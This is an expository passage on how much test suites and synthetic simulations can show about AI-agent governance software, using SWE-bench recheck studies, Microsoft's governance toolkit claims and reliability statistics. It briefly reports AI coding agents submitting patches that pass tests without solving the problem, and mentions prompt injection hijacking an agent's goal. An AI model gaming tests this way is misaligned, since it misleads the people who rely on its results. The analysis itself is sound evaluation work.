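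Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed on average. They then used a language model to write tests that would separate each AI patch from the developers' patch, and found that 29.6% of the AI patches behaved differently. A different solution can still be right, so they checked 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

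*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used coverage and planted faults to build stronger tests, then ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task required converting a database password to text before use. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without making the conversion.

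The study also helps to show that increasing coverage by running more of the code helps a little, but looking for wrong answers that still pass helps much more. Newly generated tests initially exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Extra tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and tests aimed at planted faults raised it to 251.

Some patches fix the function that the tests check but not the code that depends on it. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one in Django, a framework for building websites. The patch corrected how one function handles special characters but omitted a necessary change to the later processing of web addresses. The developers' test checked only the first function's output, so the patch passed. The payment gate could have the same problem if its tests check that the function returns "hold" and nobody checks that the bank receives no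 instruction.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used human judgement in place of more tests. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier and would have merged only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

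Maintainers turned down some of the patches for poor style, so it doesn't follow that half were broken. The agents also didn't get the chance that human contributors normally have to revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

These failure rates range from 8% to about 50%, largely because each recheck applied a more demanding standard. None of them is an estimate for governance software. Agents may have learned to write code that passes tests without fully solving the problem, which would make their patches worse than human code with the same test results. But SWE-bench has an advantage over a self-test suite because the agent that writes the patch doesn't write the tests.

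Tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests rejected patches merely for differing from the developers' fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the company withdrew that advice later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, while others required details missing from the task description. A failed test therefore needs investigation too, since the mistake may be in the test.

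### From "all tests passed" to "compliant"

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced free software that checks an AI agent's actions against a policy before they take effect, much as the payment gate does. The announcement advertises more than 9,500 tests, and a later summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, puts the number above 13,000. The announcement also calls the software the first toolkit "to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, and this list covers threats such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents.

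A large number of tests suggests that the developers took care, and it should make accidental breakage less likely. But the number doesn't show which failures the tests would catch, or whether any of the tests resembles an attack a real agent would face.

Microsoft's documentation moves from test results to broader claims. According to *AGT Conformance*, an implementation conforms if it passes the project's own suite of nine test files, one for each specification. *OWASP Agentic Top 10* marks risks on the OWASP list as "Covered" and names the component responsible for each. *Compliance Verification* describes a tool that checks whether governance controls are installed, awards grades from A to F, and can generate a compliance badge. Installing a control and passing tests of its specification are both worthwhile, but neither measures how well the control stops attacks. A customer who sees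 the badge could easily conclude that somebody has measured this.

The table lists goal hijacking as covered by the policy engine. But Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page corrupt an agent's reasoning. This is one of the main ways to hijack an agent's goal. The policy engine may still block any forbidden action the agent then attempts, so it is relevant to the risk, but a customer can't tell from "covered" how much of the risk remains.

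The same document describes a gap similar to the one in the payment gate. As of May 2026, the toolkit did not detect when individually permitted actions combined to cause harm. An agent with permission to read a database and post messages could publish a customer list. A policy that checked only whether each payment exceeded $10,000 would allow the three $10,000 payments here too. Microsoft recommended limiting the number of actions as a partial remedy and was developing policies that evaluate whole sequences.

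If a customer connects the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit's own tests could all pass anyway, because the mistake is in the customer's installation.

Microsoft discloses all this, which is more than many vendors do. In *Compliance*, it calls the mappings "internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications", and in *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* it tells organisations to do their own assessments with qualified auditors. But these warnings appear on different pages from the launch claim, and people can share a badge without them.

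Other companies can also overstate a developer's results when they repeat them. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* reports an internal Microsoft evaluation in which agents broke policy in 26.67% of cases when they had only written safety instructions, and in none when Microsoft's toolkit enforced the rules. This is good evidence that enforcement worked better than instructions in those scenarios. PolicyLayer calls it proof in the title, although Microsoft designed both the toolkit and the evaluation.

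Attestix, like Microsoft, assesses its own toolkit. Its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 (2025-2026)* rates the toolkit's coverage of identity and privilege abuse as "full" and supports the rating with a list of features and the records they produce.

### Independent validation under FIPS 140

US rules for cryptography separate a vendor's claims from an independent check. FIPS 140 is a federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. A vendor can test its own module and call it "FIPS compliant", but validation requires an accredited laboratory to test the module against the standard. A programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart then reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate.

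Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, and NIST treats encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection. The validation certificate identifies the module's version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. If the vendor changes the code, the old certificate does not automatically cover the new version.

Agent governance would be harder to validate in this way. Encryption algorithms have exact published definitions, so a laboratory can feed a module known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Nobody has published equally exact definitions of "goal hijacking" or "tool misuse". An independent laboratory could check the payment gate against a written standard without sharing the developers' interest in a pass. But if the standard required only that the gate hold each unapproved payment above $10,000,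 a gate that let through a large payment split into smaller ones would still be certified.

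## What simulation on synthetic data shows by itself

A test suite covers only the cases someone wrote down. A simulation can generate millions more and can model the system's surroundings, such as a bank's network or the clerk who approves payments. It can therefore produce failure rates for the simulated system, which look just like measurements of the real one.

A simulation that nobody has compared with the real world can still show that a mechanism's logic runs as designed, that a failure is possible in the model, that one design beats another under stated assumptions, and which assumptions the result depends on. These claims are about the code and the model, which the designers can examine directly. The simulation cannot show how often the real mechanism will fail, that there are no failures outside the model, that the mechanism can resist an adversary who adapts, or how people will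 behave, because these depend on facts about the world that the designers have only assumed.

### Running the logic and finding failures

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* includes a simple logic test of a governance layer that sits between an AI agent and a robot. In spaces shared with people, the layer has to block risky actions that no human has approved. The researchers simulated the approvals by drawing them at random. The layer blocked every unapproved request with the approval check in place and none without it. This shows that the check works and that no other part of the system blocks these requests.

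The paper says the test doesn't evaluate human judgement, which would require a study with real users. But a later table matches the approval interface to the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, and cites the 100% result. The paper does add that compliance also depends on the quality of the policies and on how an organisation uses the system.

Failures in a simulation are often more informative than successes, because one failure is enough to show that something can go wrong in the model. In the same study, the layer detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot, because of a design rule. The layer's monitor, called the watcher, reacts to nearby people only when its sensitivity setting is above 0.7, and only one of the four environment profiles had a setting that high. A real robot with the same rules would also fail to react to nearby people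 in the other three profiles, even if the simulator's physics were wrong.

Other simulated failures are artefacts, caused by the simulator and absent from the real system. Suppose the payment simulator gives each request a six-digit number and starts again from zero after a million requests. An old approval could match a new request, and the gate would pay. The company will never see this failure if the real payment system never reuses a number, but if that system reuses numbers every year, the simulation has accidentally found a real defect.

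To find out whether a failure in simulation could also occur in the real system, the designers can trace it to the step that caused it and check whether the real system has that step. Where possible, they should also replay the same inputs with the real component in place of the simulated one.

Artefacts can make a mechanism look better or worse than it is. Momha (2025), in *The Synthetic Mirror*, discusses a "verification gap", in which developers cannot be sure whether an AI system that learns from synthetic data has learned real relationships or quirks of the process that generated the data. For example, a fraud monitor trained on requests from one language model might learn to recognise phrases that model uses often. It would then perform well in simulation but badly on live requests.

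### The circularity problem

Suppose the company adds a detector that gives each payment request a suspicion score and flags any score above 1.5. The designers have no recorded violations, so they use a generator. It draws scores for harmless requests from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and scores for violations from N(3,1). The detector misses a violation if its score is 1.5 or lower. If violations have a mean score of μ, the share it misses is:

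$$P(\text{missed}) = \Phi(1.5 - \mu)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is below *z*. With μ = 3, the detector misses 6.7% of violations. If the designers simulate a million violations, the margin of error at 95% confidence is tiny:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.067 \times 0.933}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0005$$

With a million synthetic violations, the estimated miss rate of 6.7% has a 95% margin of error of 0.05 percentage points. But if real violations are subtler and follow N(1,1), the detector misses 69% of them. The synthetic violations can't show whether this is the case, because the designers chose their mean, μ, before the run. Another million would only make the 6.7% estimate more precise. Even 20 real violations would be more useful, because the detector would miss one or two of them if they matched the synthetic ones and about 14 if they followed N(1,1).

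This reasoning is circular because the simulated miss rate is the designers' assumption in another form. The circularity is easy to spot when the whole simulation fits in one formula, and harder to spot in a robot simulator.

The main experiments in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* used Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, with a robot arm on a mobile base. The researchers tested each method in 1,000 trials. In some trials, they injected a violation during the task, such as excessive force, for the watcher to detect. It detected 61.3% of violations overall. However, each detection in the simulation was random, with a probability equal to the sensitivity setting, which the researchers had set between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment.

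The paper acknowledges that this might be circular. In response, the researchers varied the sensitivity from 0 to 1, found that detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and took this as evidence of a real trade-off. But a simple formula gives almost the same results. It multiplies the sensitivity by 0.964, the detection rate at full sensitivity. For sensitivities up to 0.7, it also multiplies by 5/6, because the watcher then ignores one of the six violation types (people nearby).

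| Sensitivity setting | Reported detection | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 77.1% |

So the experiment mostly reproduced the setting the researchers had entered. It doesn't show a trade-off either, because none of the reported results gets worse as sensitivity rises. Detection improves, the robot continues unsafely less often, and recovery from failures stays at 90–92%. A more sensitive watcher would presumably raise more false alarms, but the reported results don't include them.

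The study also compared the layer with two methods modelled on published robot guardrails. Both check an action only before it starts, so they detected none of the violations that occurred later. The paper reports the difference as highly statistically significant, but it was predictable without an experiment because these methods have no part that could detect a later violation. Each of the three methods intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, because all three used the same checking code.

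Even a real measurement can mislead if it comes from a simulated setting. On the researchers' computer, the layer's checks took at most 0.72 microseconds in 99% of cases. The paper estimates that on a real robot, passing messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. That would probably still be fast enough, but the delay would be more than 100 times longer than the one measured.

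The researchers are open about having used no real robot, and the abstract mentions the simulation. But the abstract doesn't mention that they set the probability of detection themselves, so someone who read only the abstract could easily take 61.3% as a measure of how well the watcher works.

### Comparing designs

Simulation is usually better at comparing two designs than at estimating how often either will fail. Both designs face the same inputs, so a mistake in the generator often affects them in similar ways, though it can also reverse their ranking.

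Suppose the designers consider lowering the detector's threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, and they care equally about the share of violations it misses and the share of harmless requests it flags. The two thresholds then compare as follows:

| Real violations follow | Threshold | Violations missed | Harmless requests flagged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.4 |
| N(3,1) | 0.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 31.5 |
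| N(1,1) | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 75.8 |
| N(1,1) | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 61.7 |

The higher threshold performs better if the generator is right, and the lower one does if real violations follow N(1,1). The designers may well have picked 1.5 because it is halfway between 0 and 3, in which case they based both the detector and the test it passed on the same assumption.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, has a similar problem. The paper asks how much authority an organisation should give to an AI system's recommendations. It blends the AI system's recommendation with one from an established process:

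$$u_{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{reference}}$$

The weight α ranges from 0 (ignore the AI system) to 1 (follow it completely). Dixon's policy uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of current conditions, then sets α to maximise a "governance utility", which rises with good results and falls with risk, uncertainty and human intervention.

In a "synthetic governance laboratory", Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated financial markets. Dixon ran four scenarios, which differed in the quality of the AI system, 100 times each. The Bayesian policy had the highest average governance utility in three scenarios and came second in the fourth, where the AI system was persistently poor. Dixon concludes that it is the strongest general-purpose policy of the six.

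The simulation shows that the optimisation works and that, under these assumptions, the gains can be large. When the AI system improved over time, the Bayesian policy scored 0.0557 on governance utility and the runner-up scored only 0.0077. But the Bayesian policy is designed to maximise governance utility, so the comparison favours it. The paper also ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return relative to risk, and there the Bayesian policy tied for first with a simple rule based on the AI system's stated confidence.

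Another test changed only the AI system's reported confidence, and the weight α stayed the same. Dixon treats this as validation of the principle that organisations shouldn't confuse an AI system's confidence with its reliability. The principle is sensible, but the paper had already proved that α would not change, because confidence by itself does not enter the calculation. The test therefore verifies that the code matches the theorem. Dixon repeated the test with real market data and got the same result for the same reason.

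Dixon also replayed past market data with stored AI outputs. As the quality of the AI system's evidence rose from its lowest to its highest level, the average weight on its recommendations rose from 0.262 to 0.761, as the theory predicts, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.540 to −0.077. Dixon counts this test as support because it was meant to check how the policy allocates authority, not whether it makes money. That reasoning is consistent, but organisations give an AI system more authority in the hope of better decisions. In this replay the decisions got worse, although one stretch of market history cannot show whether that would usually happen.

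### Finding the assumptions that matter

Designers can learn a lot about a simulation by varying its inputs and seeing how much the result changes. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it requires no real data.

The simplest version changes each input slightly. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, warn that this can mislead when the model isn't close to linear. For example, near μ = 3, the detector's miss rate rises by about 13 percentage points for each unit that μ falls. Extending that line to μ = 1 gives a miss rate of 33%, but the true rate is 69%. The designers would do better to try every plausible value of μ.

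Changing one input at a time can also miss harmful combinations. A slow bank connection and an agent that retries after a delay might each be harmless, but together they could lead the company to pay the same bill twice. Barbedienne and colleagues make a related point about simulations with several parts. Even if the models of the agent, the network and the clerk are each good enough, their small errors can add up to a large one.

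Sensitivity analysis can also show that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, combined three measures of risk into an index and used it to sort 16 combinations of AI model and transport topic into five tiers. When they varied the weights of the three measures, an average of 75% of the combinations changed tier. They concluded that the tiers were too unstable to serve as regulatory thresholds.

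The analysis would show the gate's designers that the detector's miss rate depends heavily on μ, but it could not determine the value of μ. They should therefore look for evidence about μ first.

### Checking synthetic data against real records

Rafe and Das also checked whether synthetic crash records resembled real ones. They started with 110,001 records of fatal crashes in the United States and produced three synthetic datasets of the same size. The first came from a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the distribution of each variable and the correlations between variables. The second came from CART, which uses decision trees to generate one variable at a time from those it has already generated. The third was a control, made by adding random noise to the real records.

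Their test measures how similar records are within each dataset and across the two. If *x* and *x′* are real records, *y* and *y′* are synthetic ones, and *k* is a measure of similarity, the gap between the datasets is:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The gap is zero if the two distributions are identical. To judge whether an observed gap could be due to chance, Rafe and Das shuffled the "real" and "synthetic" labels 200 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a gap at least as large. They compared the data within each year, first for the records as a whole and then separately for weather, light, rural or urban location, and severity of injury.

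The CART data failed all five tests because the method produced too many records in the most common categories. The reported p-values, below 0.001, are more precise than 200 shuffles allow, but the failure is clear. The copula data passed, but not by a wide margin. About one shuffle in ten produced an equally large gap in the overall test (p = 0.105). The control passed easily (p = 0.825).

Rafe and Das argue that regulators should check how variables relate to each other, as well as each variable separately. This is good advice, but their results don't demonstrate the need for it. They write that the CART data would pass a casual comparison of histograms, but they also report errors of 13–35% in its individual variables, which would probably be visible in a histogram. The copula, which matched each variable to within 0.4%, would have been a better example if it had failed the overall test.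 The paper's title is about generative AI, but all three generators use older statistical methods. They leave a test of crash records written by language models to future work.

A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. It means only that the test found no difference, and each comparison used at most 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records. The test was possible because the US government records every fatal crash, while the gate's designers have no such records of violations.

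### Unmodelled failures and adversaries

A simulation can reveal failures its builders didn't expect, as the combination of a slow connection and a persistent agent might, but those failures have to come from parts that are in the model. The gate's script would never split a payment, however many times it ran. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* likewise acknowledges that its injected violations may not include new kinds of failure or problems that arise from ambiguous instructions.

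An adversary makes this worse by looking for whatever the designers left out. Adversaries also react to the defence. A fraudster who notices that large payments to new suppliers get flagged can switch to small payments to existing ones, but the scores from the detector's generator stay the same wherever the designers put the threshold.

Even if the generator were right about each attempt, its 6.7% miss rate would be poor protection against someone who can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

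$$1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 50\%$$

The designers could add an adversary to the simulation, such as a language model that sees each refusal and tries something else. This is worth doing because any success would point to a possible weakness. But if the adversary fails, the designers learn only that this particular adversary didn't succeed with the moves the simulator allowed. For example, it can't try to delete the log if the simulator has no command for doing so.

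### Simulated people

Language models have also made it easy to simulate people, including the clerk who approves payments. Social scientists have long used agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals interact and produce patterns in the group. These individuals traditionally followed simple rules, but a language model can now play each one.

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies of this kind. Some compared the results with data from real people, such as by checking whether simulated social media users shared and posted as real users did. But Larooij and Törnberg found that studies often relied on whether the behaviour looked plausible, or on measures only loosely connected to the process they wanted to explain. In one study, people tried to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones.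 If people can't tell them apart, the simulated text is convincing, but the test doesn't show how real users would respond to a new rule.

A match with a known social pattern can also be misleading. Language models are trained on a lot of social science, so a result that seems to emerge from the simulation may be a published finding the model has memorized. Models also tend to be too polite and wordy, and to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group.

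*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also warns that simulated people may behave too much alike. This could matter a lot for the payment gate. The company's losses might depend mainly on its least careful clerk, and a simulation with 50 copies of a typical clerk would not include that person.

One person classified the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review, and the search for them ended in March 2025. Language models have improved greatly since then and may now imitate people better, but measuring how much better would require data from people. Larooij and Törnberg do not think validation is impossible, and suggest that researchers at least validate the behaviour the model is meant to explain, use evidence from humans, and report several runs. For the payment gate, the designers could compare the simulated clerks' decisions with the company's approval records.

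### Truth and adequacy for a purpose

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, argues that it is misleading to call a simulation of the outside world "validated". The paper discusses models that inform public policy, such as models of how radioactive contamination would spread from a waste site. These models describe open systems, in which some of the inputs and outside influences are always unknown. According to the paper, observations that match a model's predictions can make it more credible but can't prove it true, because a different model might have made the same predictions, or two errors might have cancelled out.

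Suppose the detector missed 7% of real violations. That would fit the assumption that violations follow N(3,1). But the miss rate would be the same if the detector always missed one kind of fraud, which made up 7% of cases, and caught every other kind. A fraudster who discovered that gap could then get through every time.

In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that modellers should judge whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which also depends on who will use it and how. For example, a metro map gets distances wrong, but passengers can still use it to find the right station. Larooij and Törnberg adopt a similar standard from engineering called "operational validity", which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Regulators apply the same idea when they ask for a model's context of use.

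Parker's view is more useful to designers, who have to decide what they can use a simulation for when they know it is partly false. It also explains why a generator can be good enough for one claim and useless for another. The N(3,1) generator is adequate for checking that the detector's code flags scores above 1.5, as almost any other spread of scores would be. The generator is adequate for estimating the real miss rate only if real violations tend to score about 3, and the designers can't find that out without observing some real violations.

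Oreskes and colleagues would agree that observations are necessary. They also accepted that people can verify closed systems, such as mathematical proofs. The gate's code is close to a closed system, since its designers can read every rule in it, but the agent, the clerk and any fraudster are not.

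## How many real trials simulation can replace

Real trials of the payment gate are slow and expensive, so its designers will want simulation to replace as many as possible. Simulation can replace a useful share of them for estimating an average, such as how long a held payment waits for approval, but almost none for showing that a failure is rare, unless the designers assume something about how the simulation differs from reality.

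### The rule of three

Suppose the gate gets through *n* real trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so the designers can rule out every value of *p* that gives the run a probability below 5%. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

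Under the rule of three, if the gate has no failures in n trials, the designers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 3/n of cases. For 300 trials, that is about 1%. If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 requests came in 30 batches of ten near-identical requests, the designers would have closer to 30 trials and a bound of about 10%.

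The usable claim about the gate was that it lets through fewer than 1 in 100,000 unapproved requests above $10,000. Supporting that claim would take 300,000 trials without a failure. The company's agent makes about 4,200 requests a month, so the designers would need about six years to collect that many real trials, even if every request were unapproved and above the limit.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did the same calculation for self-driving cars at RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles that people drove. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would need this many miles without a death:

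$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. (Self-driving fleets have driven much further since then.)

This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

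The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with RAND's conclusion under that assumption if miles without accidents are the only evidence. A company that updates its driving software every month doesn't meet the assumption, so strictly speaking the count of miles restarts with each release.

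### Ultra-reliable software

Some software has to be far more reliable than a car. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical uses. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

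Even if engineers fix bugs and project the improvement forward, testing can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

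Running the tests faster than real time is more promising. This saves little time for a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs a second. But if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The payment gate is closer to this kind of system, since it handles about six requests an hour and its software can check a request almost instantly, although its designers can't speed up the clerk. Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than the test.

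In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical software often has to meet requirements near or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve and, more often still, of what they can demonstrate. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Take someone who initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then watches a system run for *t* hours without a failure. They should now believe that it will run for another *x* hours without a failure with probability:

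$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t+x)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

If *x* equals *t*, this probability is 50%. Ten years without a failure would therefore justify only even odds of another ten failure-free years, unless there were other evidence, such as a proof or a long record with similar systems.

### Why a million simulations barely help the gate

Running a million simulated requests might take minutes, so the designers may want to use them in place of the missing real trials. To do this, they need to connect the simulation to reality with *paired trials*, each of which runs the same case in both.

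Let *R* be the event that the gate fails on a case in reality, and *S* the event that it fails on the simulated version of that case. I​n some cases, the gate may fail in reality although it passed in simulation. These are hidden failures. Every real failure either also appears in simulation or is hidden, so:

$$P(R) = P(R \text{ and } S) + P(R \text{ and not } S) \;\le\; \underbrace{P(S)}_{\text{simulated failure rate}} + \underbrace{P(R \text{ and not } S)}_{\text{hidden failure rate}}$$

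This bound has the same form as the earlier one for guaranteed safe AI, and the designers can estimate both of its parts by counting failures. If a million simulations produce no failures, the simulated failure rate is below 3 in a million, or 0.0003%. If the designers also run 300 paired trials and find no hidden failures, the hidden failure rate is below about 1%. The real failure rate is then below the sum of these two limits, about 1.0003%.

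Each of these bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the designers can be only 90% confident that both are right. To be 95% confident overall, they could require 97.5% confidence in each bound, which would raise the total to about 1.2%.

| Clean simulations | Clean paired trials | Bound on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 1.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 1.0003% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 300 | 1.0000003% |
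| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.1003% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.0013% |

The million simulations haven't helped. If the gate passed all 300 real trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate from those trials alone, with 95% confidence instead of 90%.

Better statistics can't solve this problem. A gate that never fails and one that fails in 0.9% of real cases, all of them hidden, give identical results in simulation, however many cases the designers run. Only real trials can distinguish them. The faulty gate has a 6.6% chance of passing all 300 real trials, so even if a gate passes them all, the designers can't rule out a 0.9% failure rate with 95% confidence.

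To get further, the designers have to make an assumption about the hidden failures. A fairly modest one is that a software update doesn't create new ones. Suppose they run 300 clean paired trials on release 4 and then change a few lines for release 5. Without simulation, they would need another 300 real trials to get back to a 1% bound. If they assume the hidden failure rate has stayed the same, they can keep the old bound and rerun only the simulations. This could save a lot of work, but the assumption might be false, particularly if the update changes how the gate connects to the bank.

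Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, make the much stronger assumption that a detailed simulator is close to reality. They calculate how far a simple mathematical model of a robot can differ from the simulator, then design a controller that allows for the difference. This is useful because the simulator includes randomness that simple models leave out. An earlier controller that ignored this randomness collided with an obstacle 44 times in 1,000 simulator runs. The guarantee for their own controller covers the robot in the simulator, and extends to a real robot only if the assumption holds.

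The inequality also requires both rates to cover the same kind of cases, so the million simulated cases must be counterparts of cases from real use. The gate's script generated its requests from scratch, so its 0.0003% figure can't be used in the inequality.

### Estimating averages

Simulation is much more useful when results vary from case to case and the simulator can predict some of the variation. Suppose the company wants to know how long a held payment waits for approval. The designers simulate 10,000 held payments and get an average wait of 40 minutes. They also have 100 paired cases, in which the real wait was on average 6 minutes longer than the simulated one, so their best estimate of the real average wait is 46 minutes.

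This is *prediction-powered inference*. Statisticians developed it to combine a few careful measurements with many cheap predictions, for example when people classify some galaxies by hand and a computer classifies the rest. With *n* paired cases and *N* additional simulated ones, the estimate is:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{simulated}_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{real}_i - \text{simulated}_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

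A large average error in the simulator doesn't bias the estimate, because the paired cases correct it. The estimate's precision depends on how much the error varies from case to case. If every real wait were exactly 6 minutes longer than the simulated one, a single paired case would be enough to find the correction. If the simulated wait were 2 hours too long in one case and 2 hours too short in the next, the designers would need many pairs to estimate the correction, and might do better to ignore the simulator.

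A closely related method, *control variates*, multiplies the simulated results by a number β before using them. With a poor simulator, β can be close to zero, so the estimate mostly ignores it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out how much this can help. Let *F* be the real result, *G* the simulated one and ρ the correlation between them. With *n* paired and *k* extra simulated cases, the variance of the estimate is:

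$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n} - \frac{2\beta\rho\,\sigma_F\sigma_G}{n} + \beta^2\sigma_G^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Here σ<sub>F</sub> and σ<sub>G</sub> are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results. The variance is lowest when $\beta = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\rho\,\sigma_F}{\sigma_G}$. Putting this value back into the formula gives:

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\right)$$

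Real trials alone would give a variance of $\sigma_F^2/n$, so the bracket is the share of the variance that remains, and also the share of real trials that the designers still need for the same precision. This share can't fall below $1-\rho^2$, however many simulations they run. Simulation can therefore replace at most 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.5, and at most 81% at a correlation of 0.9.

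### Savings with robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested SureSim, a version of prediction-powered inference, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A robot arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. Each attempt was scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). The researchers made a 3D model of each of about 120 real objects from a single photograph, then ran the same robot software on the real and simulated versions. They used 60 of these real and simulated pairs at a time and added hundreds or thousands of simulated cases with other objects.

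Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, tested control variates on recorded drives. Their simulator reconstructs recorded scenes, so they could compare the real drive with its reconstruction on measures such as how close the car came to another vehicle. They also tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded speed.

The table compares the share of real trials that the formula predicts the researchers would still need with the share they reported.

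| Test | Correlation | Still needed by the formula | Still needed as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SureSim, arm trained on one task | 0.72 | 52% | Just under 75% |
| SureSim, arm trained on several objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | 66% | Just under 80% |
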